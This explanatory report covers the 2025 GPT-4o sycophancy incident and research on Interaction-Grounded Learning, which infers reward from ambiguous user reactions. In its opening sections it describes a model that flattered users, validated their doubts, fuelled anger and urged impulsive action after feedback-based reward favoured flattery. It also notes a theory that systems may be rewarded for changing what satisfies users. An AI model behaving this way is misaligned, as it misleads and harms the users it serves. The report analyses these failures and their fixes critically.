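On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

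OpenAI's first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In a second, more specific account, published on 2 May, OpenAI reported that the update had added a reward signal that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. The update had also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and fresher data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

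An invented calculation shows how harmless changes can combine in this way. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply 0.4 higher than a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 0.6 higher. If thumbs have a weight of w and the primary signal has the remaining 1 − w, the honest reply leads by

0.4(1 − w) − 0.6w = 0.4 − w

Shifting a quarter of the weight to thumbs ratings leaves the honest answer 0.15 ahead of the flattering one. A second shift of the same size puts the flattering answer 0.1 ahead. Testing either change separately would reveal no problem. OpenAI has not published its actual weights.

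The checks before release mostly looked good. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new model. OpenAI's standard measures in such tests are thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so the test relied on much the same kind of reaction as the new reward. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update based on the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

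Neither account states that the thumbs data passed through a reward model. The second explains that, during reinforcement learning, the model writes new replies and OpenAI rates them with its reward signals. No user would have seen those replies, so a model trained on earlier thumbs data probably scored them, which would make the signal modelled feedback. In any case, the favourable A/B test suggests that the main fault was signal error, because real users also approved of the new model at first.

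OpenAI's admission that it overrode its testers' doubts is more credible because it is embarrassing. Its two accounts are good evidence of what it did and when, but weaker evidence of what caused the sycophancy. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and wrote that each change "may have played a part". Several things changed at once, and the company did not publish a comparison with the same update without the thumbs signal, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the sycophancy came from that signal. *CharacterFlywheel* links the incident to the habit of giving thumbs at farewells, but OpenAI's accounts do not mention farewells.

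OpenAI promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B results are good, and to add tests for sycophancy. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which could discourage flattery that users soon tire of. But Carroll and colleagues' theory implies that a longer horizon can also reward a system for changing what satisfies its users.

### Inferring satisfaction from ambiguous reactions

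A system can try to work out what each reaction means instead of assuming in advance that a thumbs-up is good. *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a smart speaker that learns its owner's personal ways of expressing pleasure and annoyance. After each action *a* in context *x*, the learner observes a reaction *y*, which depends on a hidden reward *r* that is 1 if the action succeeded and 0 if it failed. The learner looks for a policy π and, at the same time, a *decoder* ψ, which converts each reaction into an estimated reward between 0 and 1.

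Xie and colleagues prove that this is possible under three assumptions:

- The reaction contains some information about the hidden reward.
- Given the hidden reward, the reaction does not depend on the context or the action. A satisfied user reacts in the same way whatever the system did to satisfy them.
- Actions chosen at random usually fail.

Maximising the decoded reward directly would not work, because a decoder that treats every reaction as a success would always win. The learner instead maximises the difference between its own decoded reward and that of random actions. Under the second assumption, this difference equals

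[V(π) − V(random)] · Δψ

where V is the true average reward and Δψ is the decoder's average output after successes minus its average output after failures. A useless decoder has a Δψ of zero.

Suppose the speaker can play any of ten songs and the owner wants only one of them, so random choice succeeds a tenth of the time. The right policy with a correct decoder scores (1 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.9. A policy that always annoys the owner, paired with a decoder that mistakes annoyance for pleasure, scores (0 − 0.1) × (−1) = 0.1. The learner therefore chooses the right pair, which scores higher. But if the owner would be happy with nine of the ten songs, the scores are reversed, and the learner would play the one song the owner dislikes. A chatbot whose ordinary replies are mostly acceptable is closer to this second case. Its designers could compare it with a policy they know to be bad, but some users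 would get that policy's replies.

In one test, the learner had to name handwritten digits from images. It received a picture of a one if it was right and a picture of a zero if it was wrong, without being told what either meant. It reached 82 per cent accuracy, compared with 86 per cent for a similar learner that received the reward directly.

The second assumption rarely holds for the reactions described above. Two equally satisfied users may react differently because one is saying goodbye and the other is answering a clarifying question. A later version, IGL-P, lets reactions differ between people but assumes that each person expresses satisfaction in the same way for all content. Microsoft Research's *Inferring rewards through interaction* gives a reason for this change: older adults click on clickbait more often, so a system that maximises clicks shows them more of it. The company reports,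 without giving figures, that IGL-P did better than a hand-designed reward in Windows Spotlight, which recommends images to millions of people.

*Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to interactions with several steps and a single reaction at the end. The system first learns how to reach each situation in which an interaction can end. It then tries final actions at random in those situations and trains a model to predict, from the user's reaction, which action it took. If one of five actions succeeds 90 per cent of the time and the others 10 per cent, the good action accounts for 0.9/1.3, or 69 per cent, of successes but only 0.1/3.7, or 3 per cent, of failures. A reaction from which the model can predict one action with high confidence therefore indicates success, even if the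 user expresses it in an unusual way.

If every final action is equally good or bad, the designers can learn nothing about the reward from the reactions, so they must choose a value, such as 0 for a conversation that can only end in "I don't know".

Zhang and colleagues prove that the system's average shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero. The leading term of their bound on total regret grows as T^(3/4) over T interactions, so halving the bound on the average shortfall takes about 16 times as many interactions, compared with 8 times for the best earlier result on single steps. In a simulation where the reaction had the opposite meaning in 30 per cent of cases, the system earned an average reward of about 0.70, close to the maximum of 0.729. In another test, it learned to ask a clarifying question before making a restaurant or cinema booking, and earned an average reward of 0.95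 out of 1. The conversations came from existing datasets and a language model wrote the wrong options, so no live users reacted to the system.

The 2026 version still assumes that, given the final situation and the hidden reward, the reaction does not depend on what happened earlier. Under this assumption, a user who had to answer three needless questions would react like one who got the same booking immediately, which conflicts with the carry-over of mood that Meta's team observed. For a chatbot, a decoder can recover only whether the user was satisfied. If the job applicant is sincerely pleased with the smoother letter, which still names the wrong company, a perfect decoder will score that reply as a success.
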